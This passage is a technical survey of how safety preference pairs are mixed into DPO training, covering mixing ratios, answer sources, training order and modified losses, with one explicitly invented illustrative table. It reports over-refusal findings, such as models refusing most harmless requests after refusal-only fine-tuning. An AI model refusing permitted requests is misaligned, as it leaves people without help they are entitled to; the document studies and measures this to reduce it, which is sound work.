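Few experiments have varied the share of safety pairs in DPO. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) built mixtures with 0%, 15% and 100% safety pairs for an 8B model in six languages. With the 15% mixture, SFT on the chosen answers cut harmful answers by 56.6% from the base model. After DPO from an SFT checkpoint of this kind, the total reduction was 54.7%, and the final model won 71% of comparisons with the base model. The safety pairs therefore roughly preserved the reduction from SFT. This does not show that 15% is the right share, because the three mixtures contained about 60,000, 35,000 and 5,000 pairs, so the amount of training changed along with the ratio. The evaluation did not measure over-refusal.

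Newer experiments on mixing ratios mostly concern supervised fine-tuning. *GR-SAP* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned for tasks such as mathematics, with safety data making up 0% to 30% of the mixture. A share of 10% worked well, but larger shares often made safety worse. On one test, Llama 3's harmful score rose from 0.86% to 8.07% as the share approached 30%. *DataRx* (2026) also reports cases where more safety data made attacks more successful, and found that safer models usually refused more harmless requests. Both studies suggest that too much safety data can make a model less safe, but neither gives a ratio for DPO.

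### The safety data in Tülu 3 and Llama 3

In *Tulu 3* (2024), safety and related prompts made up 110,983 of the 939,344 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (12%) and 63,695 of the 425,145 available for DPO (15%). The final DPO mixtures, with 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model, had no separate safety component. The prompts reused from supervised fine-tuning may have included safety prompts, but the report doesn't give the number.

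Even if the share of safety prompts were known, the share of safety pairs would not be, because a harmful prompt becomes a safety pair only if the safe answer wins. GPT-4o chose between the answers by rating their helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, but not their harmlessness. The developers then picked the mixture with the best average score across many tests, so a gain elsewhere could offset a fall in safety.

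| Model | Safety score after SFT | After DPO | Average of all tests after SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 72.6 | 76.2 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 77.5 | 79.6 |

At all three sizes, the average rose while safety fell. When the developers removed the safety data from supervised fine-tuning, the 8B model's safety score dropped from 93.1 to 74.7, while the average of the other eleven scores fell by about half a point. They concluded that the safety data was "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning it had little effect on other skills. They did not report the same experiment for DPO.

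Meta added safety data to the DPO stage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes mixing adversarial prompts, borderline prompts and general helpfulness data, and running several experiments to find the best proportions. Borderline prompts are close to the line between safe and unsafe requests, and help the model learn where that line is. Meta did not publish the ratios, but reports that the best mixture depended on model size. In supervised fine-tuning, 8B models needed a higher proportion of safety data than 70B models to become comparably safe, and their false refusals were harder to avoid. Meta also used different DPO safety mixtures for different model sizes.

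### Whose answers to use

Developers often take the chosen answers from a stronger model and the rejected ones from the model they are training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that this can work badly for safety. They fine-tuned six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on a mixture of general and safety data, then built preference pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts in several ways and ran DPO on each set.

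Each model received 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a set often used in jailbreak research. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer scored 5. The table shows the success rates for two of the models and the average for all six.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
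| Human-preferred answer from the original dataset | The model's own | 64% | 68% | 57% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 56% | 66% | 54% |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | 50% | 68% | 55% |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same six | 26% | 40% | 28% |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 30% | 39% | 22% |
| Preferred answer in the original human-labelled pair | Other answer in that pair | 27% | 41% | 26% |
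| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 16% | 29% | 14% |

The model's own answers gave the lowest success rate for all six models. A second set of prompts, from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, supported the same conclusion.

However, the first three methods differ from the last in more than the source of the answers, because they treat the outside answer as better without checking. If the model had already refused the request, a GPT-4o refusal would add almost nothing, and a GPT-4o answer that complied would teach the wrong behaviour. The fairer comparison is between the three methods in which a reward model picked the best and worst answers. Among these, the average success rate was 14% with the model's own answers, against 22% and 28% with answers from several models. This advantage is smaller, and for Qwen2 7B the rates were 27% with its own answers and 30% with the eleven-model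 pool, a difference well within the error of a 100-request test.

Wang and colleagues also measured general performance, but on models trained with a separate set of 10,000 general prompts. Average scores on five tests differed by no more than about two points between the methods. Some individual scores differed more. For one version of Mistral 7B, training with GPT-4o's answers gave an MMLU score of 37%, compared with 43% for the model's own answers and 47% for the original dataset, but it also gave the highest TruthfulQA score of the group. The experiment never combined the safety and general pairs, so it doesn't show how a model trained on a mixture would behave. The main results also don't include the SFT checkpoints' attack success rates or any measure of over-refusal.

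The proposed explanation is that models learn superficial cues. When GPT-4o's answers were the chosen responses and the model's own were the rejected ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the two groups nearly perfectly. A model can lower the loss on such pairs by learning to sound like GPT-4o, without learning which requests to refuse. Across all the datasets, pairs that were moderately easy to separate produced the safest models. Pairs that were very hard to separate worked less well, perhaps because the two answers hardly differed in safety.

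Wang and colleagues did not identify the cues. They tried three corrections on the pairs with human-preferred chosen answers, for which one model's attack success rate was 51%. The rate was 49% after matching the average lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% after matching the answers' relevance to the prompt. There is therefore stronger evidence that easily separated pairs can fail than there is for any explanation of why they fail. Curci and colleagues found a similar problem with general pairs written by two models, which makes a stylistic shortcut more plausible.

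Older work suggests the opposite. *Safer-Instruct* (2023) reports that DPO on HH-RLHF did not improve on supervised fine-tuning, and suggests this was because both answers in a pair came from the same model and were too similar. DPO worked better on pairs whose answers came from different sources. Meta similarly found pairs particularly effective when their answers were nearly orthogonal in an embedding space, meaning that their numerical representations had little in common.

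These findings are compatible if the two answers in a pair should behave differently but come from the same model. A refusal and a harmful answer from one model can be far apart in an embedding space, while two refusals from that model would be too similar. Razin and colleagues' results fit this interpretation, since training Llama on pairs of its own answers lowered its refusal rate when most pairs contained two refusals. None of these experiments varied the source of the answers independently of their behaviour, so this remains an interpretation.

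Some developers already build pairs this way. The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes choosing refusals that the SFT model generated with a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) over refusals written by people. The human-written refusals were improbable under the SFT model, and training on them raised the refusal rate too far and made the model forget other skills. The report gives no figures for either effect.

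The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling several answers from each SFT model and pairing the ones that a safety judge scored highest and lowest. The best answer had to score above 3 and beat the worst by at least one point. The developers also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. That filter reduces length bias, but it would also discard very clear contrasts, such as a two-sentence refusal paired with a page of harmful instructions. A one-point gap may also let through two refusals of slightly different quality. A developer who copies this method should check how many of the remaining pairs contrast refusal with compliance.

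A stricter filter can remove useful pairs. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) describes a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Removing the pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe made the trained model much safer, but losing the safe pairs also made it much less helpful. Pairs of safe answers belong in the general part of the mixture, where they teach the model which of two acceptable answers is more useful. DPO on newly generated answers, labelled by a reward model, reached about the same safety rate as PPO.

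### Harmless requests that look harmful

If every prompt containing the word "kill" comes with a chosen refusal, the model can rank those pairs correctly by favouring refusal whenever the word appears. Contrastive pairs remove this shortcut by matching a harmless look-alike prompt, such as the question about killing a frozen computer process, with a chosen answer that helps and a rejected one that refuses. Tülu 3 reports that including such prompts in supervised fine-tuning helped prevent over-refusal.

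The best harmless look-alikes match the harmful requests in everything except the harm. If the harmful prompts include fictional frames or formatting instructions, the harmless ones should too. Wording matters even for plain requests. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained on harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on such instructions. Training prompts must also stay separate from the test prompts. Tülu 3's developers found overlap with their safety tests in several datasets and removed 0.7% to 5.4% of the prompts from each.

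Models can learn to over-refuse very quickly when their training data contains no harmless requests. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, fine-tuned five models on refusals alone and tested them on about 12,000 Arabic prompts. Three of the models refused more than 80% of harmless requests within 10 training steps, and the other two did so within 30. Adding harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data restored much of the distinction between how the models treated harmful and harmless requests.

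They then ran DPO with 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless pairs. The harmless pairs ranked two helpful answers in one version and ranked a helpful answer above a refusal in the second. The table shows refusal rates before and after DPO with the second version for the four models they tested directly.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, SFT | After DPO | Harmful requests refused, SFT | After DPO |
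|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5% | 16.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.6% | 17.9% | 92.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6% | 13.7% | 92.4% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0% | 31.3% | 92.8% | 96.2% |

The same kind of mixture made three models refuse less and the fourth refuse more. None of the four refused both more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones. ALLaM's refusals of harmless prompts fell by a negligible 0.2 points, while its refusals of harmful prompts fell by 4.2. The drop in refusals of harmful prompts may overstate the rise in harmful answers, because in a human check of answers from the study, only 25 of the 44 non-refusals to harmful prompts were harmful.

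Two Llama models trained on the first version of the data refused 29.5% and 74.8% of harmless requests. Their runs were labelled as using different orders of the training files, but the software reshuffled the data, so the order may not explain the gap. A gap this large between single runs is a good reason to repeat any promising mixture with several seeds.

There is no standard ratio of harmful requests to harmless requests that resemble them. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tests 15 combinations of 1,000 to 1,400 safety examples and 600 to 1,400 examples against over-refusal, and settles on 1,200 of each. Equal numbers are a reasonable starting point, but in Zbib and colleagues' runs an equal split moved models in opposite directions.

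### One run or separate stages

A developer can mix safety and general pairs in one DPO run or train on them in sequence. SACPO, a method described in *BSO* (2026), trains for helpfulness first and safety second. In sequential training, each stage may undo the effects of the one before.

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested both orders on models that use software tools. The 144 tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark that simulates the tools and scores safety and helpfulness separately, each from 0 to 3. Most requests were legitimate but risky. One asked the model to increase a patient's medication without giving the new dose, so the safe course was to ask. Plaut trained four models with DPO on half the tasks, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with three seeds. To measure how much safety training survived a later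 helpfulness stage, he calculated

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{\text{safety}(S\to H)-\text{safety}(H)}{\text{safety}(S)-\text{safety}(H)},$$

where $S$ and $H$ stand for training on safety and on helpfulness, and the arrow gives the order. A value of 1 means that helpfulness training left the safety gain intact, and 0 means that it erased the gain. The average was 0.84. In the opposite order, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived. Safety training dominated the result whether it came first or last.

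Plaut also trained models jointly, on pairs chosen by the average of their helpfulness and safety scores, but these models fell on the same line as the others, losing helpfulness in proportion to the safety they gained. Some answers in the training data scored well on both, so better behaviour was possible. However, joint training had far fewer pairs, and Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was weak, which would also explain why safety persisted. The result may also not carry over to chat models, where safety mostly means refusing harmful requests. In Tülu 3, for example, a DPO stage aimed mainly at general skills reduced the safety gained in supervised fine-tuning.

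Joint training is the simpler default, because the general pairs can counteract excessive refusal throughout the run. A separate safety stage lets the developer try several safety sets without repeating the compute-intensive general run. If that stage comes last, it should include some general and look-alike pairs, and the developer should then measure capability again against the original SFT checkpoint.

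The order of pairs within a stage may also matter. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) ordered safety pairs by difficulty and updated the reference model during training. They matched the safety of ordinary DPO with 75% of the data. A mixing ratio that works with one training schedule may therefore be too high or too low for another.

### Running a mixing sweep

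Because no published ratio is reliable enough to copy, a developer needs to compare several on the model in question. The general pairs should stay the same in every run, so that only the safety data changes. With $G$ general pairs, a safety share of $s$ requires

$$S=G\,\frac{s}{1-s}$$

safety pairs, counting harmful requests and look-alikes together. For 100,000 general pairs, shares of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% take about 2,000, 5,300, 11,100 and 25,000 safety pairs. Each larger set should contain all the smaller ones, and the ratio of harmful requests to look-alikes should stay fixed. A second, smaller sweep can then vary that ratio at the most promising share.

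Adding safety pairs also lengthens training. The run with a 20% share has a quarter more steps than the run with none, which could change the results on its own. To check, the developer can do one more run with 25,000 extra general pairs in place of the safety pairs. If the extra general pairs change capability or the win rate by as much as the safety pairs did, the cause is probably the longer training.

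For each run, the developer should plot win rate, capability, harmful compliance and over-refusal against the safety share, with the SFT checkpoint's values as horizontal lines. The numbers below are invented to show how to read such a sweep.

| Safety share | Win rate against SFT checkpoint | Change in capability | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | n/a | n/a | 10% | 6% |
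| 0% | 68% | +3.0 points | 16% | 2% |
| 5% | 67% | +2.9 points | 9% | 3% |
| 10% | 66% | +2.8 points | 6% | 5% |
| 20% | 62% | +2.6 points | 5% | 13% |

If the developer decided in advance that neither harmful compliance nor over-refusal may exceed the SFT checkpoint's level, the 5% and 10% mixtures pass. Moving from 10% to 20% safety pairs prevents one more harmful answer per hundred harmful requests but causes eight more refusals per hundred harmless ones. A developer who looked only at win rate would add no safety pairs.

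Zbib and colleagues recommend the same order of work: measure the starting model, set the target, search for mixtures that meet it, then repeat the best ones with other seeds and judges. In their data, raising the target for refusing harmful requests from 90% to 95% increased over-refusal by 8 to 23 percentage points, and for one model no mixture reached 95%. The target therefore has to reflect how people will use the model.

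Small models can reduce the compute a sweep needs, but their results may not hold at larger sizes. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) mixed privacy pairs into preference training at a range of shares. Accuracy at preferring harmless answers fell steadily as the privacy share rose in a model with 270 million parameters, but not in one with 2 billion. This result and Meta's finding that smaller models need proportionally more safety data suggest using small models to rule out poor answer sources and bad look-alikes, then testing at least three safety shares again at full size.

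## Changing the loss and the training settings

When better data does not remove a regression, a developer can change how DPO learns from the pairs. Beta, the learning rate and the length of training are the easiest to change because they need no new code or labels. Dozens of papers propose new losses instead, but few compare them with well-tuned standard DPO.

### Beta, learning rate and the number of steps

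Beta affects how long each pair keeps influencing the model. Let $h$ be the change in the chosen answer's log-probability minus the change in the rejected answer's, so the margin is $m=\beta h$. A pair loses nearly all its weight by a margin of 4, which corresponds to an $h$ of 8 if beta is 0.5, 40 if beta is 0.1, and 400 if beta is 0.01. With a small beta, DPO therefore keeps pushing the two answers apart long after the model ranks them correctly.

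Beta limits how far DPO moves the model from its reference only on the recorded pairs. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, varied beta on Llama 3.1 and found that it did not predictably control how far the model moved overall. At a beta of 0.01, the quality of the model's answers collapsed, which made its safety score meaningless because incoherent answers can't help anyone cause harm. They cite earlier work in which DPO performed best at a beta of about 0.1 and worse at about 0.01 and at 1 or above.

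The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Lowering it, or training for fewer steps, limits every change to the model, including the useful ones. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) shows this trade-off for supervised fine-tuning. Models trained at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ learned the new task but forgot a lot. Lowering the rate to $10^{-5}$ reduced forgetting, but the models did not reach the same performance on the new task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two.

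Early stopping has to rely on capability and safety tests, because the loss and the margin can keep improving while other abilities decline. Yuan's routing task had already lost accuracy by step 20, so a developer needs to save checkpoints from very early in the run. Many runs lower the learning rate towards zero. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run has missed the small updates at the end, and may differ from the final model of a run planned to be half as long. If an early checkpoint looks best, the developer should repeat the run at that length.

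### Choosing beta by the margin

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, ran DPO on three 7B models at 13 values of beta between 0.0005 and 0.1. The logic score came from three short probes that compared the probabilities each model gave to right and wrong answers. For Llama 2, the final margin and the logic score correlated at −0.91, so choosing the run with the largest margin would have meant choosing one of the worst at logic. For Mistral the correlation was +0.27, though runs with larger margins tended to do worse on probes of output format and negation.

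A margin is a poor basis for choosing beta because beta is one of its factors. Mistral's final margin was 1.4 at a beta of 0.0005 and 8.3 at a beta of 0.1. If these margins include beta, as they do in the standard loss, dividing by it gives an $h$ of 2,800 for the first run and 83 for the second. The first run, despite its smaller margin, would then have moved the two answers' probabilities apart about 34 times as far. Pollanen calls a larger beta "higher alignment pressure", but by this measure the model moved less at the larger beta.

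Pollanen's other findings are weaker. Mistral's logic score was positive at only three values of beta and never exceeded 0.16. At a nearby beta, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.13, so the positive scores may be mostly due to chance. Pollanen also reports that a high beta does lasting damage. Models trained for 200 steps at a beta of 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 averaged a lower logic score (−0.12) than models trained for only 200 steps at 0.01 (+0.29). But the first group trained for twice as long, and no run spent all 400 steps at 0.01. Pollanen also applied DPO directly to pretrained models, whereas developers normally do supervised fine-tuning first.

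### Drift from the original model and forgetting

A more useful measurement is how far the model's whole range of answers has drifted. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured drift as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{0}\,\|\,\pi)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{0}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{0}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $\pi$ is the model after it, and the prompts $x$ come from the new task. The average runs over answers from the original model, not the trained one.

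One study trained many versions of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, then tested abilities the training did not cover. Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting at the same performance on the new task. A curve that predicted forgetting only from how far each model had drifted from the original accounted for 71% of the variation across the language models.

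In a small image-recognition experiment, drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for 34% to 58%. The network could label an even number with any even digit and an odd number with any odd digit, so many labellings were equally correct. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labelling would cause the least drift. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that drift mattered more than the algorithm.

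They did not test DPO, and the closest method they tested was a form of SimPO, which has no reference model. A model trained this way on right and wrong answers from outside sources drifted and forgot roughly as much as one trained with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers caused less drift, whether or not the training also used wrong answers. DPO on off-policy pairs may therefore carry a similar risk, though its reference model could reduce it.

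Chen and colleagues also found on-policy data valuable, although the link between drift and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. Supervised fine-tuning improved Llama 3.1 8B's instruction following by 25 points but lowered its average score on other tasks, including two safety tests, by 28 points. Reinforcement learning raised instruction following by 18 points and lowered the average on the other tasks by 3. Removing the penalty for drift made little difference in most cases. Fine-tuning on answers the model generated only once, before training, still caused forgetting, but generating new answers before each pass removed most of it. By analogy, developers who run several passes of DPO might reduce forgetting by sampling new pairs before each pass.

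Tracking drift takes little compute. The developer samples answers from the SFT checkpoint once, then computes their log-probabilities under each DPO checkpoint. Checkpoints where drift rises suddenly need a full evaluation. Low drift doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a change confined to a few harmful requests would hardly affect the average drift.

### Losses that protect the chosen answer

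The simplest change to the loss is a retention term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

The setting $\alpha$ is hard to choose. Cho and colleagues point out that the upward push on the chosen answer has strength $\beta\sigma(-m)+\alpha$. With the common values $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, DPO contributes 0.05 at the start and the retention term contributes 1. DPO's contribution shrinks as the margin $m$ grows while the retention term's stays constant, so training becomes more and more like supervised fine-tuning. Some versions divide the retention term by the answer's length. For a 200-token answer, that lowers the term's contribution from 1 to 0.005, a tenth of DPO's initial push. A value of $\alpha$ from another project is therefore meaningful only if both projects handle length the same way.

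The retention term stopped the fall in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but not the collapse on Yuan's routing task.

DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty only when the chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\big(m-\lambda\max(0,\,-\hat r(y_w))\big).$$

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive for pairs of mathematics solutions that differ by only a few tokens. Suppose the two solutions are identical until one has "7 × 8 = 56" and the other has "7 × 8 = 54". The text before that point has the same probability in both, so it cancels out of the margin and DPO does nothing to keep it likely. After that point, DPO raises the probability of the remaining steps in one solution and lowers that of almost identical steps in the other, so the correct steps can easily become less likely.

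Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces DPO's loss with a squared one:

$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The DPO loss always falls a little as $h$ grows, but the IPO loss rises once $h$ passes a target, which is 5 with a beta of 0.1. The next table shows these losses for four possible outcomes, with the same beta, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a $\lambda$ of 5.

| Change in log-probability, chosen | Change in log-probability, rejected | DPO loss | Change in retention term | DPOP loss | IPO loss |
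|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | −20 | 0.018 | −2.0 | 0.018 | 1,225 |
| −10 | −50 | 0.018 | +1.0 | 1.313 | 1,225 |
| +2.5 | −2.5 | 0.474 | −0.25 | 0.474 | 0 |
| −10 | −15 | 0.474 | +1.0 | 4.511 | 0 |

The retention term and DPOP both penalise a fall in the chosen answer's probability. IPO limits how far apart the answers move, but its loss is zero in the last row even though both have become much less likely. Training can also lower the DPOP loss by making the rejected answer less likely, without making the chosen answer more likely. In the second row, if the rejected answer's log-probability fell by 110 instead of 50 and the chosen answer's stayed the same, the DPOP loss would drop to 0.007. Cho and colleagues make this objection in general terms.

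Their own method, Bounded-DPO, limits what the model can gain by suppressing the rejected answer. In the margin, it replaces that answer's probability with a mixture,

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\kappa\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\kappa)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x).$$

With $\kappa$ at 0.5, the mixture can't fall below half the reference probability. At a beta of 0.1, even reducing the rejected answer's probability to zero adds only 0.07 to the margin, so any further increase has to come from making the chosen answer more likely. Cho and colleagues prove that if the loss falls at every step, the chosen answer keeps at least $1-\kappa$ times its original probability. The proof covers a single pair, so it doesn't rule out interference between pairs in a real dataset.

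SimPO constrains something different:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big).$$

SimPO compares average log-probabilities per token, so a difference in length alone can't lower the loss, and $\gamma$ sets the target gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Because the loss has no reference model, only the learning rate and the number of steps keep the model near its SFT checkpoint. This may help explain SimPO's lower scores in school mathematics.

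### Displacement-resistant losses

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* traces displacement to the penalty from which DPO is derived. It replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a more general one, built from a function $f$ of the ratio $t=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w)-\beta f'(t_l)\big),$$

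where $f'$ is the slope of $f$. Standard DPO has $f(t)=t\log t$, which is smallest when $t$ is $1/e$, or about 0.37. The paper proves that the same loss results from a version of the original problem in which the penalty covers only the recorded answers. If some unrecorded answer has at least as high a reward, every optimal solution to that version cuts the recorded answers to 37% of their original probability or less.

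A displacement-resistant loss needs an $f$ whose minimum is at a ratio of 1 or more. Its slope must also go to minus infinity as the ratio approaches zero, or the derivation of a DPO-style loss breaks down. The paper's example, SquaredPO, uses $f(t)=(\log t)^2/2$, which gives each answer an implicit reward of $\beta(\log t)/t$.

This reward changes very quickly when an answer becomes less likely. At a beta of 0.1, if the rejected answer's log-probability falls by 3 and the chosen answer's doesn't change, the SquaredPO margin is 6. Plain DPO would need a fall of 60 to reach the same margin. SquaredPO may therefore reduce displacement largely because pairs stop affecting training much sooner. Displacement can still happen, since both log-probabilities can fall as long as the rejected answer's falls further.

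In experiments that trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO overall. The evaluation relied on judges' preferences and did not measure refusals or performance on mathematics and code.

### Losses that separate safety from helpfulness

A single preference label can't show whether an answer was preferred because it was safer or because it was more useful. Several methods treat safety and usefulness separately.

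| Method | Change to DPO | Labels required |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained DPO | Ranks answers by helpfulness minus a weighted safety cost | A helpfulness score and a safety cost for each answer |
| SACPO | Runs DPO for helpfulness, then again for safety | Pairs ranked for helpfulness and pairs ranked for safety |
| BFPO | Uses an IPO-style target that depends on which answers are safe | A helpfulness ranking and a safe or unsafe label for each answer |
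| SafeDPO | Demands a larger margin when only the chosen answer is safe | A preference ranking and a safe or unsafe label for each answer |
| Balanced DPO | Gives the chosen and rejected answers different weights | Preference pairs only |
| Suan | Weights pairs by their current ranking and penalises drift on both answers | Preference pairs only |

Constrained DPO and SACPO start from the same problem: maximise the reward $r$ while keeping the average safety cost $c$ below a limit. With a multiplier $\mu$ that sets the price of unsafe answers, the solution is

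$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r-\mu c)/\beta}=\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}\big]\,e^{-\mu c/\beta}.$$

Constrained DPO works with the combined score $r-\mu c$ and adjusts $\mu$ until the model meets the limit. SACPO uses the right-hand side, where the part in brackets is the target of DPO for helpfulness. A second DPO run can therefore take the helpfulness-trained model as its reference and train on safety pairs with a beta of $\beta/\mu$. The two methods give the same model only if each run reaches its exact optimum, which doesn't happen in real training. In Plaut's experiments, the order of safety and helpfulness training changed how much of each survived, which is a reason to measure both again after the second run.

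SafeDPO changes the data as well as the loss. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, it swaps them, and if both are unsafe it drops the pair. When the chosen answer is safe and the rejected one is unsafe, it subtracts a fixed amount $\Delta$ from the margin:

$$-\log\sigma(m-\Delta).$$

A positive $\Delta$ keeps easily ranked safety pairs influential for longer. If $\Delta$ is 4, a pair with a margin of 4 has a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.018 if $\Delta$ is 0.

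### Balanced DPO

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO overfits when a model finds one answer in a pair much easier to predict from the prompt than the other. They measure this by how much the prompt reduces the model's average uncertainty about the next token, and call the reduction $I$. The loss then multiplies the two implicit rewards by weights:

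$$a_w=\frac{2I_l^{\,\alpha}}{I_w^{\,\alpha}+I_l^{\,\alpha}},\qquad a_l=\frac{2I_w^{\,\alpha}}{I_w^{\,\alpha}+I_l^{\,\alpha}}.$$

$\alpha$ sets how strongly the weights respond to the imbalance. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the value used in the paper, a chosen answer with twice the $I$ of the rejected one gets a weight of 0.52, and the rejected answer gets 1.48. Another factor keeps the overall step about as large as in plain DPO.

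They trained three models on 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful requests. For the harmful requests, they always chose a safe answer over an unsafe one. Building this dataset required safety labels, although the loss does not need them. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on StrongREJECT and under two jailbreak methods: GCG, which adds a computer-generated string to the request, and PAIR, in which another model repeatedly rewords the request. The GSM8K rows give accuracy.

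| Model | Test | Before | DPO | SimPO | SafeDPO | Balanced DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | StrongREJECT | 80.5 | 84.0 | 78.9 | 86.5 | 92.0 |
| | GCG | 97.4 | 93.5 | 85.1 | 90.9 | 98.6 |
| | PAIR | 58.0 | 76.0 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 |
| | GSM8K | 71.2 | 72.3 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 72.7 |
| Mistral 7B | StrongREJECT | 47.1 | 70.3 | 61.1 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
| | GCG | 77.0 | 65.3 | 74.8 | 46.7 | 81.8 |
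| | PAIR | 32.0 | 72.0 | 12.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| | GSM8K | 39.0 | 39.8 | 31.4 | 38.4 | 38.7 |
| Vicuna 7B | StrongREJECT | 67.5 | 78.9 | 73.6 | 80.5 | 85.6 |
| | GCG | 75.4 | 90.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 | 90.9 |
| | PAIR | 44.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 58.0 |
| | GSM8K | 16.1 | 16.6 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 16.5 |

Balanced DPO has the best safety score in every row, and its GSM8K accuracy stays within about a point of plain DPO's. The size of the safety improvement is less certain. PAIR used 50 prompts, so Balanced DPO leads DPO there by one, two or four answers. On StrongREJECT, the 8-point lead for Qwen2 is too large to be sampling error alone, but the 3-point lead for Mistral could be. Zhao and colleagues also compared values of $\alpha$ using StrongREJECT scores on Qwen2, the test and model with the largest lead.

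They ran only the unsafe prompts from XSTest and did not measure over-refusal, so some of the gain may come from refusing more requests of every kind.

SafeDPO does not clearly improve on plain DPO here. It gained about 2 points on StrongREJECT for each model but lost 3, 19 and 11 points under GCG.

### Suan

Cherednichenko and Klypa designed Suan by deciding first how strongly each pair should push the model, then finding a loss with that behaviour:

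$$-\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}+\tau\Big)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\log\cosh\Big(\tfrac12\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big).$$

The first part compares the two answers' current probabilities, without the reference model. A pair that the SFT checkpoint already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore starts with almost no influence, whereas DPO gives every pair an initial weight of 0.5. The second part grows when either answer's probability moves above or below its value under the reference model, so it directly opposes displacement. Its slope has an upper limit, so it cannot overwhelm the first part.

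The formula may give too little weight to some safety pairs. Any particular long answer has a very low probability, because that probability is a product over many tokens. If the chosen answer is a two-sentence refusal and the rejected one is a page of harmful instructions, the refusal will usually be more likely, even if the model often complies. Suan would then learn little from a pair that should matter. A developer with such data could check how many safety pairs have almost no weight at the first step.

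Cherednichenko and Klypa fine-tuned pretrained models from eight open model families on general instructions, then trained them on safety preferences. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, they measured over-refusal, with XSTest and OR-Bench. Models trained with DPO and SafeDPO resisted harmful requests best but refused more harmless ones and wrote worse answers. IPO avoided those problems but made the models only slightly safer. Suan made them nearly as safe as DPO did, without the extra refusals or loss of quality. Raising beta in Suan also kept the model closer to the reference model in a predictable way, which it did not do in DPO.

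The comparison favours Suan in that its settings were tuned on helpfulness, safety and over-refusal, while the other methods used their published defaults. A better-tuned DPO run might have closed some of the gap. The quality scores came from a judge model, so the results don't show whether Suan preserves accuracy in mathematics or code.

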